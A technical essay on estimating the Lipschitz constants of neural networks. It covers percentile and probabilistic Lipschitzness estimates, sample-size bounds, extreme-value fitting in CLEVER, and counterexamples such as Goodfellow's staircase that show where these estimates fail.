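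Noise is a much weaker reason to use a percentile when the data are a model's outputs, because their only error is rounding. The percentile may therefore hide real steepness. If rounding is the only concern, one can drop pairs closer than some minimum distance, or allow for the error with a tolerance term, and still report the maximum.

### What the percentile claims

The 99th percentile is the smallest number q such that the ratio of a random pair is at most q with probability at least 99 percent. The ratio of a new pair drawn in the same way exceeds q with probability at most 1 percent, but there is no limit on how far it can exceed q. This guarantee also depends on the source of the inputs and the rule for pairing them.

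The running example shows how much the pairing rule matters. Its slope is 1 up to 0.9 and 10 beyond. Draw two inputs independently and uniformly, and suppose that one lies a distance a below 0.9 and the other a distance b above it. Their ratio is

1 + 9b / (a + b),

which exceeds a value r when a is less than b(10 − r)/(r − 1). For r between 1.9 and 10, adding up this condition over all b from 0 to 0.1, and doubling because either input can be the lower one, gives a probability of 0.01(10 − r)/(r − 1). Pairs with both inputs above 0.9 have a ratio of 10 and add another 0.01. The total simplifies to

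P(ratio exceeds r) = 0.09 / (r − 1), for r from 1.9 to just below 10.

Setting this to 5 percent gives r = 2.8, so the 95th percentile is 2.8, little more than a quarter of the true constant.

Now keep only the pairs whose inputs are close together. The model and the percentile stay the same, but the estimate rises:

| Largest distance allowed | Share of pairs kept | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
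| 1 (no limit) | 100% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 10 |

At a limit of 0.1, slightly more than 5 percent of the remaining pairs lie entirely in the steep part, so the 95th percentile equals the true constant. The same holds for any smaller limit. Readers therefore need to know the pairing rule to interpret a percentile, just as they need to know the norm to interpret a Lipschitz constant.

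The agreement at short distances is luck, because it depends on the steep part covering enough of the inputs, in this case a tenth. If the steep part covered only the last 4 percent, the 95th percentile for very close pairs would be 1, even if the slope there were 10,000. The percentile for very close pairs does not reflect any steep region that contains a smaller share of those pairs than the percentile discards.

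The exceptions can also be concentrated on particular inputs. In the running example, about 10 percent of very close pairs have a ratio of 10. Away from the border at 0.9, these are all the very close pairs above 0.9 and none of those below. If one brand of camera produced all the inputs above 0.9 and no others, its owners would encounter the steep part every time, regardless of the average over all cameras.

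### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

A percentile estimate has a formal counterpart called probabilistic Lipschitzness. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, define it for two inputs x and y drawn independently from a distribution D. With k for the claimed constant, ρ for the largest distance that counts as close, and α for the share of exceptions allowed, the condition is

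P( ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ k ‖x − y‖, given that ‖x − y‖ ≤ ρ ) ≥ 1 − α.

The smallest k that satisfies this is the percentile at level 1 − α of the ratios of close pairs. Each row of the table above is an example with α = 5 percent. If α is zero and the distance has no limit, the condition becomes the ordinary Lipschitz condition, except on sets of inputs with zero probability under D. Mangal and colleagues restrict the condition to close pairs because robustness is mainly about small changes to the input.

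The idea appears in both learning theory and program verification. In learning theory, if class labels of 0 and 1 have Lipschitz constant L, inputs with different labels must be at least 1/L apart, so two classes that touch have no finite constant, even if they touch only in a tiny region. A probabilistic condition avoids this problem by allowing a few exceptions near the border. *Learning from Interval Targets* cites a 2013 paper by Urner and Ben-David for this condition and suggests interpreting its own percentile the same way.

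In program verification, Mangal and colleagues take the property from a 2019 paper by Mangal, Nori and Orso. They argue that requiring a low global constant is too strict for most networks, because ordinary training does not enforce one.

They want to prove the condition rather than estimate it. Their method needs a generative network, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. The method takes a small box of these lists, computes a region that contains every image the network can produce from the box, and calculates a certified bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant over that region. If the bound is at most k and the region is small enough, the probability of the box counts towards the proof. They implemented the calculation for a single box but only sketched the search for enough boxes to complete the proof.

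Their measurements suggest that the search would be very hard. The generative network for handwritten digits takes 100 random numbers. For boxes that extend 0.00001 to either side of their centre, the bounds on the classifier's constant ranged from 10.7 to 17.5. For boxes that extend 0.001 or more, every bound was 115.4, which holds for all the images the network could produce. Proving a value of k below 115.4 with boxes of equal width in every direction would therefore require boxes that extend less than 0.001 to either side. Each of these holds a probability of less than 10⁻³⁰⁹, so no computer could check enough of them.

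Sampling avoids this problem by accepting a small chance of error. It can also use real held-out images, whereas a proof of this kind covers only images the generative network produces. But sampling needs pairs of images within ρ of each other. A collection of photographs may contain no such pairs, and then the condition cannot be estimated from the data. Adding small perturbations to held-out images gives close pairs, but the percentile then describes those perturbations rather than natural variation between images.

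One can also fix the constant and report the share of pairs that exceed it, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* does. The paper trains a classifier with a penalty on ratios above 0.032. After training, the share of sampled pairs that still exceeded this value was 25 percent for MNIST (handwritten digits), 55 percent for Imagenette (photographs) and 95 percent for CIFAR-10 (small colour images). So 0.032 was roughly the 75th percentile of the ratios for MNIST but only the 5th for CIFAR-10.

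On MNIST the mean was 0.028, below the requested limit, although a quarter of the pairs were above it. Making the penalty ten times heavier cut the share of pairs above the limit to 4 percent on MNIST, 13 percent on Imagenette and 40 percent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy barely fell on MNIST, but on Imagenette it fell from 66 to 31 percent. All these shares were measured by adding noise to training images, so they could well be higher for held-out images.

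### Percentiles and fitted slopes

Some authors also fit a straight line to the output changes and report its slope. The slope can be far below the percentile, as it was in a test by Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026). Their paper, *Entropy-informed Decoding*, proposes considering more candidates for a language model's next token (a word or part of a word) when the model is uncertain. Their analysis assumes a Lipschitz condition, under which a slight change in the next-token probabilities changes the log-likelihood of the best continuation only slightly.

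In one test, researchers took 25 prompts from each of four sets of mathematics, programming and science problems. They made small random changes to the vectors that represent each prompt inside the model, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved and how much the log-likelihood of the continuation changed. The 95th percentile of the ratio between these two changes was about 1.5, while the slope of a least-squares line through the origin was about 0.04.

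The two numbers differ so much because they weight the measurements differently. If tᵢ is the shift in probabilities and vᵢ the change in log-likelihood for measurement i, the fitted slope is

Σ tᵢvᵢ / Σ tᵢ² = Σ wᵢ (vᵢ / tᵢ), where wᵢ = tᵢ² / Σ tⱼ².

It averages the same ratios but weights each one by the square of its shift, whereas the percentile counts every measurement equally. Since no ratio is negative, the steepest 5 percent of measurements can have at most 0.04/1.5 of the weight, which is less than 3 percent. Their shifts must therefore be smaller than average. This is plausible because the log-likelihood of a long continuation also depends on later tokens, so it can change even when the next-token probabilities barely change.

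The choice between the percentile and the maximum affects how many samples the analysis requires. The analysis multiplies the Lipschitz constant by the distance between two sets of probabilities and subtracts the product from the best token's lead over a rival. The number of samples needed to pick the right token grows with the inverse square of the remaining lead. With a lead of 1 and a distance of 0.5, a constant of 0.04 leaves 0.98, while a constant of 1.5 leaves 0.25 and requires about 15 times as many samples.

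Evans and colleagues read both numbers as support for their assumption. The numbers do support it for typical small changes to a prompt. But the assumption is about what follows two different choices of token, which may be a much larger change, and it has to hold for every such choice, not just 95 percent of them.

### How many ratios are enough

The percentile of a sample is only an estimate of the true percentile, and it can be too low. For independent ratios, a short calculation shows how large the sample must be. Each ratio falls below the true 99th percentile with a probability of at most 0.99, so the probability that all N of them do is at most

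0.99ᴺ.

The chance that N independent ratios all fall below the true 99th percentile is 0.99^N, which drops below 5 percent at N = 299. With 299 ratios, the largest is thus at least as high as that percentile with 95 percent confidence. The same confidence takes 59 ratios for the 95th percentile and 2,995 for the 99.9th, or about 3/α ratios when a share α of exceptions is allowed.

The running example confirms the figure. In it, 1 percent of random pairs lie entirely in the steep part, so the 99th percentile is exactly 10, and 299 independent pairs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one pair from that 1 percent.

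With more ratios, one need not use the largest. The k-th largest ratio falls below the true 99th percentile only if fewer than k ratios reach that percentile. Among 1,000 independent ratios, about ten reach it on average, and the binomial probability that fewer than five do is about 3 percent. The fifth largest is therefore at or above the true percentile with about 97 percent confidence. The confidence falls to about 93 percent for the sixth largest and about 54 percent for the tenth largest, which many people would call the 99th percentile of the sample.

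This confidence makes the estimate somewhat higher than necessary. On average, a new pair's ratio exceeds the fifth largest of 1,000 ratios about 0.5 percent of the time, rather than 1 percent. A larger sample brings this figure closer to 1 percent. With 10,000 ratios, the 84th largest gives 95 percent confidence, and a new pair's ratio exceeds it about 0.84 percent of the time.

The calculation holds for any network size, number of input dimensions and distribution shape, provided that nobody used the sampled inputs to train or choose the model and that new pairs come from the same source.

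In the test by Evans and colleagues, one change per prompt would give 100 ratios. The fifth largest would be at least as high as the true 95th percentile with only about 56 percent confidence. To raise that confidence above 95 percent, one would have to report the second largest ratio.

Conformal prediction, a method for putting error bars on a model's predictions, also uses a high percentile of values computed from held-out data. In *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) apply it to a network that reconstructs the pressure, temperature and flow inside a heat exchanger from sensors and operating conditions. They divide the network's errors on held-out calibration data by its own uncertainty estimates. A high percentile of these quotients sets the width of the error bars, which are meant to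 cover 95 percent of the true values.

Conformal prediction guarantees this coverage on average over possible calibration samples, which is weaker than having confidence in the coverage from the particular sample at hand. For sensitivity ratios, the tenth largest of 1,000 is enough for this average guarantee, because a new independent ratio exceeds it with a probability of at most 10/1,001, just under 1 percent. Kobayashi and colleagues also point out that their coverage does not hold at every location in the heat exchanger simultaneously. A percentile of sensitivity ratios can likewise hold for 99 percent of pairs and still fail throughout one part of the input space.

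### Pairs that share an input

The calculation above assumes that the 299 ratios come from independent pairs, so it does not apply to the set of all pairs formed from a small sample. For example, 25 inputs give 300 pairs, but pairs that share an input are not independent. In the running example, at least one of these 300 pairs has a ratio of 10 only if two or more of the 25 inputs are above 0.9, which happens with a probability of 73 percent rather than 95 percent.

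The chance of finding a steep pair can be much lower when the pairs share inputs. Suppose a model gives an extreme output for about 0.5 percent of inputs, so that any pair containing one of these inputs has a large ratio. About 1 percent of random pairs are then steep, as in the running example. But 25 inputs have only a 12 percent chance of including an extreme one, and if they include none, all 300 ratios are small. The 300 pairs are therefore no more likely to include a steep pair than 12 or 13 independent pairs would be.

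The extra pairs are still useful. Using all pairs instead of only separate ones keeps the share of steep pairs correct on average and never makes it more variable. In the running example, 46 inputs are enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one ratio of 10 if all pairs are used, whereas the same chance takes 299 separate pairs, or 598 inputs. But one can't know that 46 are enough without knowing the function.

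The simplest remedy is to shuffle the inputs, split them into disjoint pairs, and apply the calculation to the n/2 ratios. The result is exact and protects against rare extreme inputs. One can still compute the ratios for all the other pairs, and their maximum remains a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Resampling by input uses all the pairs. It works as follows:

1. Draw n inputs from the sample at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
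2. Form all pairs among them, leaving out any pair of an input with its own copy, and compute the percentile.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take a high value from the resulting list, such as the 95th percentile, as an upper confidence limit.

Drawing inputs rather than pairs is essential because it keeps together all the ratios that one input affects. The confidence limit is approximate and least reliable for very high percentiles. If none of the 25 inputs above is extreme, no resample will contain an extreme input either, and the method will assign high confidence to an estimate that is far too low.

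The same problem arises with perturbations. Testing one held-out image with 1,000 random directions at 20 step sizes gives 20,000 ratios, and their 99th percentile may describe the neighbourhood of that image very precisely. But it gives almost no information about other images, for which the sample size is one. A better test spreads the same 20,000 ratios over 1,000 images, keeps the largest ratio for each image, and takes a percentile over the images. If the fifth largest value is 4, then with about 97 percent confidence, a test of the same kind would find no ratio above 4 for at least 99 percent of images.

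Inputs can also depend on each other before pairing. For example, neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the unit to shuffle or resample is the whole video.

### What the discarded pairs contain

The main objection to percentile estimates is that they discard the pairs an attacker would look for. An attacker searches for the starting point and direction that change the output most, rather than drawing perturbations at random. The search succeeds if the attacker can reach even one steep pair.

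In the running example, the classifier with a rival score of 1.4 has a margin of 0.5 at x = 1. Dividing this margin by 2.8, the 95th percentile for random pairs, gives a supposedly safe radius of about 0.18, but the decision changes at a distance of 0.05.

A high percentile can be far below the Lipschitz constant even for a function with no rare steep region. For a linear function of a 784-pixel image with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the 99th percentile of the ratio over random directions is only about 0.09. The discarded 1 percent includes the directions an attacker would use, with ratios up to 1. Using more random perturbations would make the estimate of the 99th percentile more precise, but the percentile itself would still be about 0.09.

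*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* describes a training penalty that lowers the ratios for random noise. One of its tests uses an attack that searches for the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted class. On MNIST, the penalty raised the average size of this change from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.194 with and without the penalty, so the penalty gave no measurable protection against this attack. These results don't isolate the effect of the ratios, because the penalty can also shrink the margins, but they show that lower ratios for random noise need not make an attack harder. The paper does not treat its safety radius as certified, and it warns that an attack can exploit gaps where training did not sample.

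The usual argument for a high percentile is that many uses involve no attacker. Kobayashi and colleagues' heat exchanger has noisy sensors, but the noise is not chosen to cause the largest error. When they added random noise to their network's inputs, the typical error grew by less than 3 percent on average over the reconstructed quantities, and by at most 5.7 percent for any one of them. A maximum found by gradient ascent would make the network seem far more fragile than it is in use.

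This reply is correct for claims about how often something happens. If q is the 95th percentile, then for at least 95 percent of pairs the output changes by no more than q times the input distance. But a claim about the average change needs something more, because the discarded pairs also count towards an average. In the example with noisy labels, the 95th percentile of the ratio was 1.24, while its mean was infinite. If the outputs can differ by at most B, the average output change satisfies

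average output change ≤ q × (average input distance) + 0.05 B.

If the output is a probability, B is 1. With q = 3 and an average distance of 0.01, the limit is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. The 0.05, which is most of the limit, comes from the 5 percent of pairs that the percentile leaves out.

Repeated use also weakens the claim. If a controller relies on the 99th percentile at every step, and each step has an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding it, the probability of at least one exceedance in 100 steps is 63 percent. If a single exceedance can cause a crash, the designer has to choose the percentile based on the total risk over all the steps. Keeping that risk below 1 percent over 100 steps requires roughly the 99.99th percentile and, by the calculation above, about 30,000 independent ratios to estimate it with 95 percent confidence.

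## Extrapolating from sampled values to the true maximum

One can extrapolate from the sampled ratios to estimate how far the true Lipschitz constant lies above the largest of them. The resulting estimate can be closer to the constant than the largest ratio or a percentile would be, but it can also overshoot, so it is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

### How slowly the sampled maximum rises

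If the steep part of the running example shrinks to a width of 0.0001, the slope is 1 up to 0.9999 and 10 beyond. The probability that 1,000 sampled gradients all miss the steep part is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 90 percent. Even 10,000 gradients all miss it 37 percent of the time, and about 30,000 are needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one hit. Until the first hit, every sampled slope is exactly 1, so the sample contains no evidence of the slope of 10.

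*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* applies the percentile calculation of the previous section in a slightly looser form from learning theory. With

N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

samples, less than a share ε of pairs exceeds the estimate, with confidence 1 − δ. The paper concludes that with enough data the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. That step needs a further assumption about the function. In the narrow example, only 0.02 percent of random pairs have a ratio above 1, so an estimate of 1 easily meets the condition for ε = 1 percent and is still ten times too low.

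Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, prove a result about the constant itself. They fix a grid of values in advance, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and round the largest ratio up to the next grid value. If the true constant is 10, the rounded estimate is a valid upper bound as soon as one sampled pair has a ratio above 8. Let Γ be the probability that a random pair does. With t independent uniform inputs, the estimate is valid with probability at least

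1 − (1 − Γ)^⌊t/2⌋.

In the original running example, Γ is 0.09/7, or about 1.3 percent, and 464 inputs are enough for 95 percent confidence. In the narrow version, Γ falls to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ and the formula requires about 470 million inputs. This is far more than necessary, because the formula counts only separate pairs. With all pairs, about 47,000 inputs give a 95 percent chance that two of them land in the steep part. But choosing the sample size requires knowing Γ, which depends on the unknown function.

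The number of input dimensions matters even more. For inputs drawn uniformly from the unit cube in d dimensions, Malherbe and Vayatis show that a random pair's ratio exceeds s times the true constant with probability at most

5 exp(−c d s²),

where c is a fixed positive number. The number of inputs needed to come within a given fraction of the constant therefore grows exponentially with d. Two random points in the cube are about √(d/6) apart, while a Lipschitz function of many independent coordinates rarely strays far from its average, so the typical ratio is small. Gradients avoid this particular problem. For a linear function, a single gradient gives the exact constant in any dimension.

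Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, assume that the function is twice continuously differentiable and the n inputs are uniform. They prove that, for small δ, the probability that no pair has a ratio of at least (1 − δ)L − C₀δ is at most

3 exp(−n κ δ^(2d−1)),

where κ depends on the dimension and C₀ is a constant that grows with the function's curvature. The exponent comes from the worst case, in which the function is steepest at a single point. A nearly maximal ratio then requires one input just uphill of that point and one just downhill, each inside a narrow cone along the gradient. The cone's length is δ and its angle is also proportional to δ, which makes its volume proportional to δ^(2d−1).

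Halving δ thus multiplies the sample size by 2 in one dimension, by about 524,000 in ten, and by a number with 472 digits in 784. A gradient-based estimate needs only one input near the steepest point, so the factor drops to 2^d, or about 1,000 in ten dimensions. The theorem gives a sufficient sample size, so an easy function may need far fewer inputs. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because their kinks violate the smoothness assumption.

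A known bound on the second derivatives also makes an upper estimate possible. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011), a paper on choosing among a continuum of options with noisy rewards, divides the unit cube into m^d cells and averages the function in each. It multiplies the differences between neighbouring cells' averages by m to approximate the slope, and the error shrinks as m grows. The paper calls its estimate "rather crude". With ten cells per side, a ten-dimensional input requires 10 billion cells.

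Without such a limit, data yield only lower confidence bounds, such as Keslin's for noisy simulations. The method finds the smallest λ for which some function with Lipschitz constant at most λ fits the measured averages. A function fits if its standardized errors add up to less than a cut-off, which the true function's total exceeds with probability α. This λ is therefore no larger than the true constant with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes normally distributed noise, variances between fixed limits, more than three repeated measurements at each input, and inputs drawn independently from a closed and bounded region. Under these conditions, the bound approaches the true constant from below as the number of inputs grows.

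Keslin adds that a large α gives an upper bound "in some sense", because a stricter cut-off raises λ. The stricter cut-off does this by making the fitted function follow the noise more closely, but the outputs of a neural network have almost no noise. For a model with a single output, the smallest constant that fits exact outputs is the largest sampled ratio.

### The shape of batch maxima

Extrapolation can work if the sampled maximum rises gradually rather than in jumps. Suppose the true constant is 10 and the share of gradient norms within t of it is (t/10)⁵. The largest of 1,000 gradient norms is then about 7.7 on average, and halving its distance from 10 takes 32 times as many samples. But the maxima of repeated batches of 1,000 vary in a regular way, and one can estimate the true constant from the shape of their distribution.

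Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, describes such scatter. Draw n independent values, keep the largest, and repeat. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the distribution of these batch maxima as n grows. If it settles to a non-trivial limit after suitable shifting and rescaling, the limit belongs to one of three families. In each, G(y) is the probability that the maximum is at most y:

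- Gumbel: G(y) = exp(−exp(−(y − a)/b)), with no upper limit on y.
- Fréchet: G(y) = exp(−((y − a)/b)^(−c)) for y above a, also with no upper limit and with a heavier tail.
- Reverse Weibull: G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 from a upward.

The parameter b sets the scale and c sets the shape. In the reverse Weibull family, a is the upper limit on the maxima. If the sampled values are Jacobian norms, this limit is the Lipschitz constant.

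To see how this family arises, suppose that for small t the share of gradients within t of the constant L is about K t^c. The probability that all n gradients in a batch are at most L − t is

(1 − K t^c)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n K t^c),

which is the reverse Weibull formula with a = L and b = (nK)^(−1/c). In the example, a is 10, b is about 2.5 and c is 5.

A finite Lipschitz constant bounds the gradient norms, which rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel family. Batch maxima can still approach a Gumbel distribution if the share of gradient norms within t of the bound shrinks faster than any power of t as t approaches zero. Choosing the reverse Weibull therefore assumes something about gradients too rare to appear in the sample.

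Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the values of a, b and c that give the largest product of probability densities at the observed batch maxima. The fitted ceiling can't be below the largest observed maximum, since the density at that maximum would then be zero. In the example, the largest of 500 batch maxima would be about 9.3, and a good fit would put the ceiling at about 10.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks the fit by measuring the largest gap between the fitted G and the share of observed maxima at or below each value. It rejects the fit if this gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. With 500 maxima and the usual 5 percent level, the threshold is about 0.06, so a fit can be wrong by several percentage points anywhere and still pass. The test also covers only the range of the observed maxima, while the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond that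 range.

The true maximum is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Around a smooth peak inside the region, the Jacobian norm falls with the square of the distance from the peak. It therefore stays within t of its maximum out to a distance proportional to √t, which in d dimensions gives a neighbourhood with volume proportional to t^(d/2). The shape c is then d/2, which is 5 for the ten inputs in the example and 392 for a 784-pixel image if the norm varies in every direction.

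For such a large c, the reverse Weibull is almost the same as a Gumbel distribution, which has no ceiling. If we substitute y = a − b + bz/c, the exponent becomes −(1 − z/c)^c, which is close to −exp(−z). The maxima cluster around a − b with a spread of about b/c, so the ceiling is above the cluster by about c times the spread. Fits with c = 50 and c = 500 can match the same 500 maxima almost equally well, even though the ceiling is ten times as far above the cluster in the second fit.

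### From pair slopes to CLEVER

The idea came from global optimization, the search for a function's highest or lowest value. Some methods there, such as Strongin's formula, multiply the largest observed slope by a fixed factor. *On Using Estimates of Lipschitz Constants in Global Optimization* (1990) shows that, for a class of one-variable functions, this procedure misses the optimum however large the factor. In 1996, G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang instead applied extreme value theory to the slopes between pairs of sampled points of a one-variable function.

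Weng and colleagues brought the approach to neural networks in 2018 with CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. They replaced the slopes between pairs with gradient norms in a ball around a test image. For one image and one rival class, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius 5 around the image.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin by backpropagation, and keep the largest gradient norm.
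3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which takes 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and take its ceiling as the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide the margin at the image by this constant, and report the quotient or 5, whichever is smaller.

The reported number, the CLEVER score, estimates how far one can move the image in any direction before the chosen rival class scores higher than the predicted class. If no rival is specified, one computes the score for every other class and keeps the smallest. The gradient norm has to match the way input distance is measured. For example, if distance is the largest change in any pixel, the gradient norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives.

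On a graphics card of the time, a batch took 2.9 to 8.9 seconds for three ImageNet classifiers, so the full procedure took between 24 and 74 minutes per image and rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score as the full procedure. This shows that the score is repeatable, but it could still be inaccurate, because a fit can consistently give the wrong maximum.

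Uniform sampling in a high-dimensional ball of radius 5 takes nearly all the gradients from a thin shell near the surface. The share of the volume within distance r of the centre is (r/5)^d, so for 784 pixels the chance that even one of the 512,000 points lies closer than 4.9 is about 7 percent. The Euclidean attacks on the same networks needed distances of about 2.6 or less on average, so the fit estimates how steep the margin is near the image from gradients measured much farther away.

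Weng and colleagues ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on every fit. For ten of their eleven networks, at least 98 percent of the fits passed in every setting. The lowest pass rates, 93 to 98 percent, belonged to an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, which cap their output at a fixed maximum. Only about 95 percent would pass if the maxima came from a known reverse Weibull distribution and were tested against it. Higher rates are expected when the same maxima are used both to fit the curve and to test it, so they are weaker evidence of a good fit than they appear.

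An attack can refute a CLEVER score. If an attack changes the decision at distance r, the margin has fallen to zero over that distance, so the true constant is at least the margin divided by r. A score above r therefore means the estimated constant is too small. A score below every known attack distance may still be too high, because a better attack could succeed at a distance smaller than the score.

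The comparison included two attacks and scores from Wood and Zhang's pair slopes. This table gives averages over test images for some of the networks. For the attacks, it shows the smaller of the two average distances. An MLP is a fully connected network, and a CNN is a convolutional network.

| Network and rival class | Distance | Smallest attack | CLEVER | Pair slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN, least likely | Largest pixel change | 0.313 | 0.090 | 0.996 |
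| MNIST CNN, least likely | Euclidean | 2.377 | 1.257 | 9.947 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN, least likely | Euclidean | 0.836 | 0.156 | 2.630 |
| MNIST bounded ReLU, least likely | Euclidean | 2.349 | 3.312 | 52.058 |
| CIFAR-10 MLP, runner-up | Euclidean | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |

On the MNIST CNN, the estimate from pair slopes implies that an image is safe until some pixel changes by 0.996, but an attack succeeds without changing any pixel by more than 0.313. The method underestimates the constant because fitting a curve to the maxima of pair slopes does not correct for averaging over distance or for pairs that are poorly aligned with the steepest direction. CLEVER's estimate of 0.090 is consistent with the attacks.

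The last two rows show CLEVER failing as well. Its average Euclidean score was above the average attack distance in 5 of the 33 combinations of network and rival class, including all three for the bounded ReLU network. CLEVER probably fails on that network because many capped units are flat at distance 5, which lowers the gradients there. The network's scores also kept changing as Weng and colleagues added batches, and the researchers recommend a larger sample for it.

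Averages can also hide failures on individual images. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the score exceeded the distance of a successful Euclidean attack for 25 percent of images when the rival class was the least likely one, and for 15 percent when it was the runner-up. For the other two ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4 percent. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was usually small. But these percentages are minimums, since a stronger attack could show that more scores were too high. When they measured distance by the largest pixel change, no ImageNet score exceeded the distance found by either attack.

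### The staircase counterexample

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs a network on which the method fails completely. Take any classifier that is easy to fool, and first round each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255.

The rounding barely affects the classifier's decisions, but h is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore treats the margin as constant and gives the network the best possible score.

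A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If each ramp takes up a fraction s of its step, applying this staircase to the input of the running example makes the steepest slope 10/s. When s is one millionth, the Lipschitz constant is 10 million, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that 1,000 sampled gradients are all zero.

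Fooling CLEVER on images requires much narrower ramps, because any of the 784 pixels may land on one. To keep all 512,000 gradients at zero with probability 96 percent, s must be about 10⁻¹⁰. That is narrower than the gaps between most 32-bit numbers in the pixel range, so in ordinary software the ramp would again be a jump.

Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He also argues that the theory's conditions never hold exactly on a computer, because rounding makes every function either constant or discontinuous. For instance, a sigmoid unit can be so close to its maximum that the software rounds its gradient to zero, and the user then gets a good score and no warning.

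Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can apply the staircase when running the network and ignore it when computing gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, for attacks. *On Extensions of CLEVER* also points out that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and computes gradients by backpropagation instead of finite differences.

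The test of the technique used 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network. One version of the network reduced each colour channel of the images from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the images as JPEGs. With a random rival class, the average robustness score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with compression. Neither change raised the score, so the technique removed the false impression that these changes make the network more robust.

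The reply works for transformations the designer knows about. It doesn't help if the flat stretches arise inside the network during training, or if a steep region is too small to sample. The corrected score also describes the network behind the staircase, not the staircase and network combined. When pixels are reduced to 3 bits, a tiny change can move a pixel across a threshold and shift its value by about an eighth of the full range. The gradients of the plain network do not reflect this jump.

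The same paper extends CLEVER to networks with smooth activations. Let m be the margin at the image, s its gradient norm there, and H the largest rate at which the gradient changes within the ball. At distance r the margin is at least m − sr − Hr²/2, so the decision cannot change before

r = (−s + √(s² + 2Hm)) / H,

or before the edge of the ball, if that comes first. One gradient gives s exactly, so only H requires sampling and a fitted ceiling. On a small CIFAR-10 network with random rival classes, this score averaged 0.036 and the original score 0.049, compared with an attack distance of 0.264. The new score was higher for 24 percent of the images, and for 82 percent when the rival was the runner-up. The extension can tighten the radius, but an underestimate of H still makes the radius too large.

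### A network with four slopes

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) compares CLEVER with a method that gives guaranteed bounds on the maximum. The method divides the input region into boxes and computes, for each box, an interval that contains every possible gradient norm. It rounds all intervals outward so that rounding error cannot invalidate them. It then discards boxes that cannot contain the maximum and halves the rest along every coordinate, repeating until the upper and lower bounds are close enough. With d input dimensions, each halving turns one box into 2^d, which limits the method to about ten dimensions if it needs any splitting.

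The first test uses a random network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units. The region extends 10⁻⁷ to either side of a point where the kinks of both units meet. The validated method gave a constant of 0.3227, and CLEVER gave 0.2816, which is 12.7 percent too low. Three programs based on certified methods gave 0.0411, which is 87 percent too low, because they did not control rounding error.

Zhou and colleagues print the weights, from which one can work out every slope of this network. The gradient norm depends only on which hidden units are active:

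| Active hidden units | Gradient norm |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Both | 0.0411 |
| Second only | 0.2816 |
| First only | 0.3227 |

CLEVER returned the second-largest slope. Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain this, because the steepest part covers about 1.4 percent of the region and a batch of 1,024 points would miss it less than once in a million tries. Rounding is a more likely explanation. The inputs are near −4.8 and −7.4, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ apart, more than twice the width of the region, so in 32-bit arithmetic the samples would collapse to a handful of distinct points. CLEVER also caught up with the validated method as Zhou and colleagues enlarged the region, which fits this explanation. Jordan and Dimakis had already found errors on other small networks by comparing CLEVER with exact values.

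With exact arithmetic, nearly every batch would contain a point with slope 0.3227, so the 500 maxima would all be equal. The sampled maximum would already be correct, but there would be no scatter from which to estimate a ceiling.

An appendix by Weng and colleagues shows that this is a general feature of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The kinks of the U hidden units divide the d-dimensional input space into at most

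C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from U. The gradient is constant within each region, so its norm takes only finitely many values. For two units and two inputs, the formula gives the four regions in the table.

If the steepest region covers a share p of the sampling ball, the gradient norm at a random point equals the true maximum with probability p. The chance that a batch of n points misses this region is (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so for large n nearly every batch maximum equals the true maximum. The distribution therefore lacks the smooth tail that the reverse Weibull fit assumes, and no shifting or rescaling makes the batch maxima converge to any of the three limit families.

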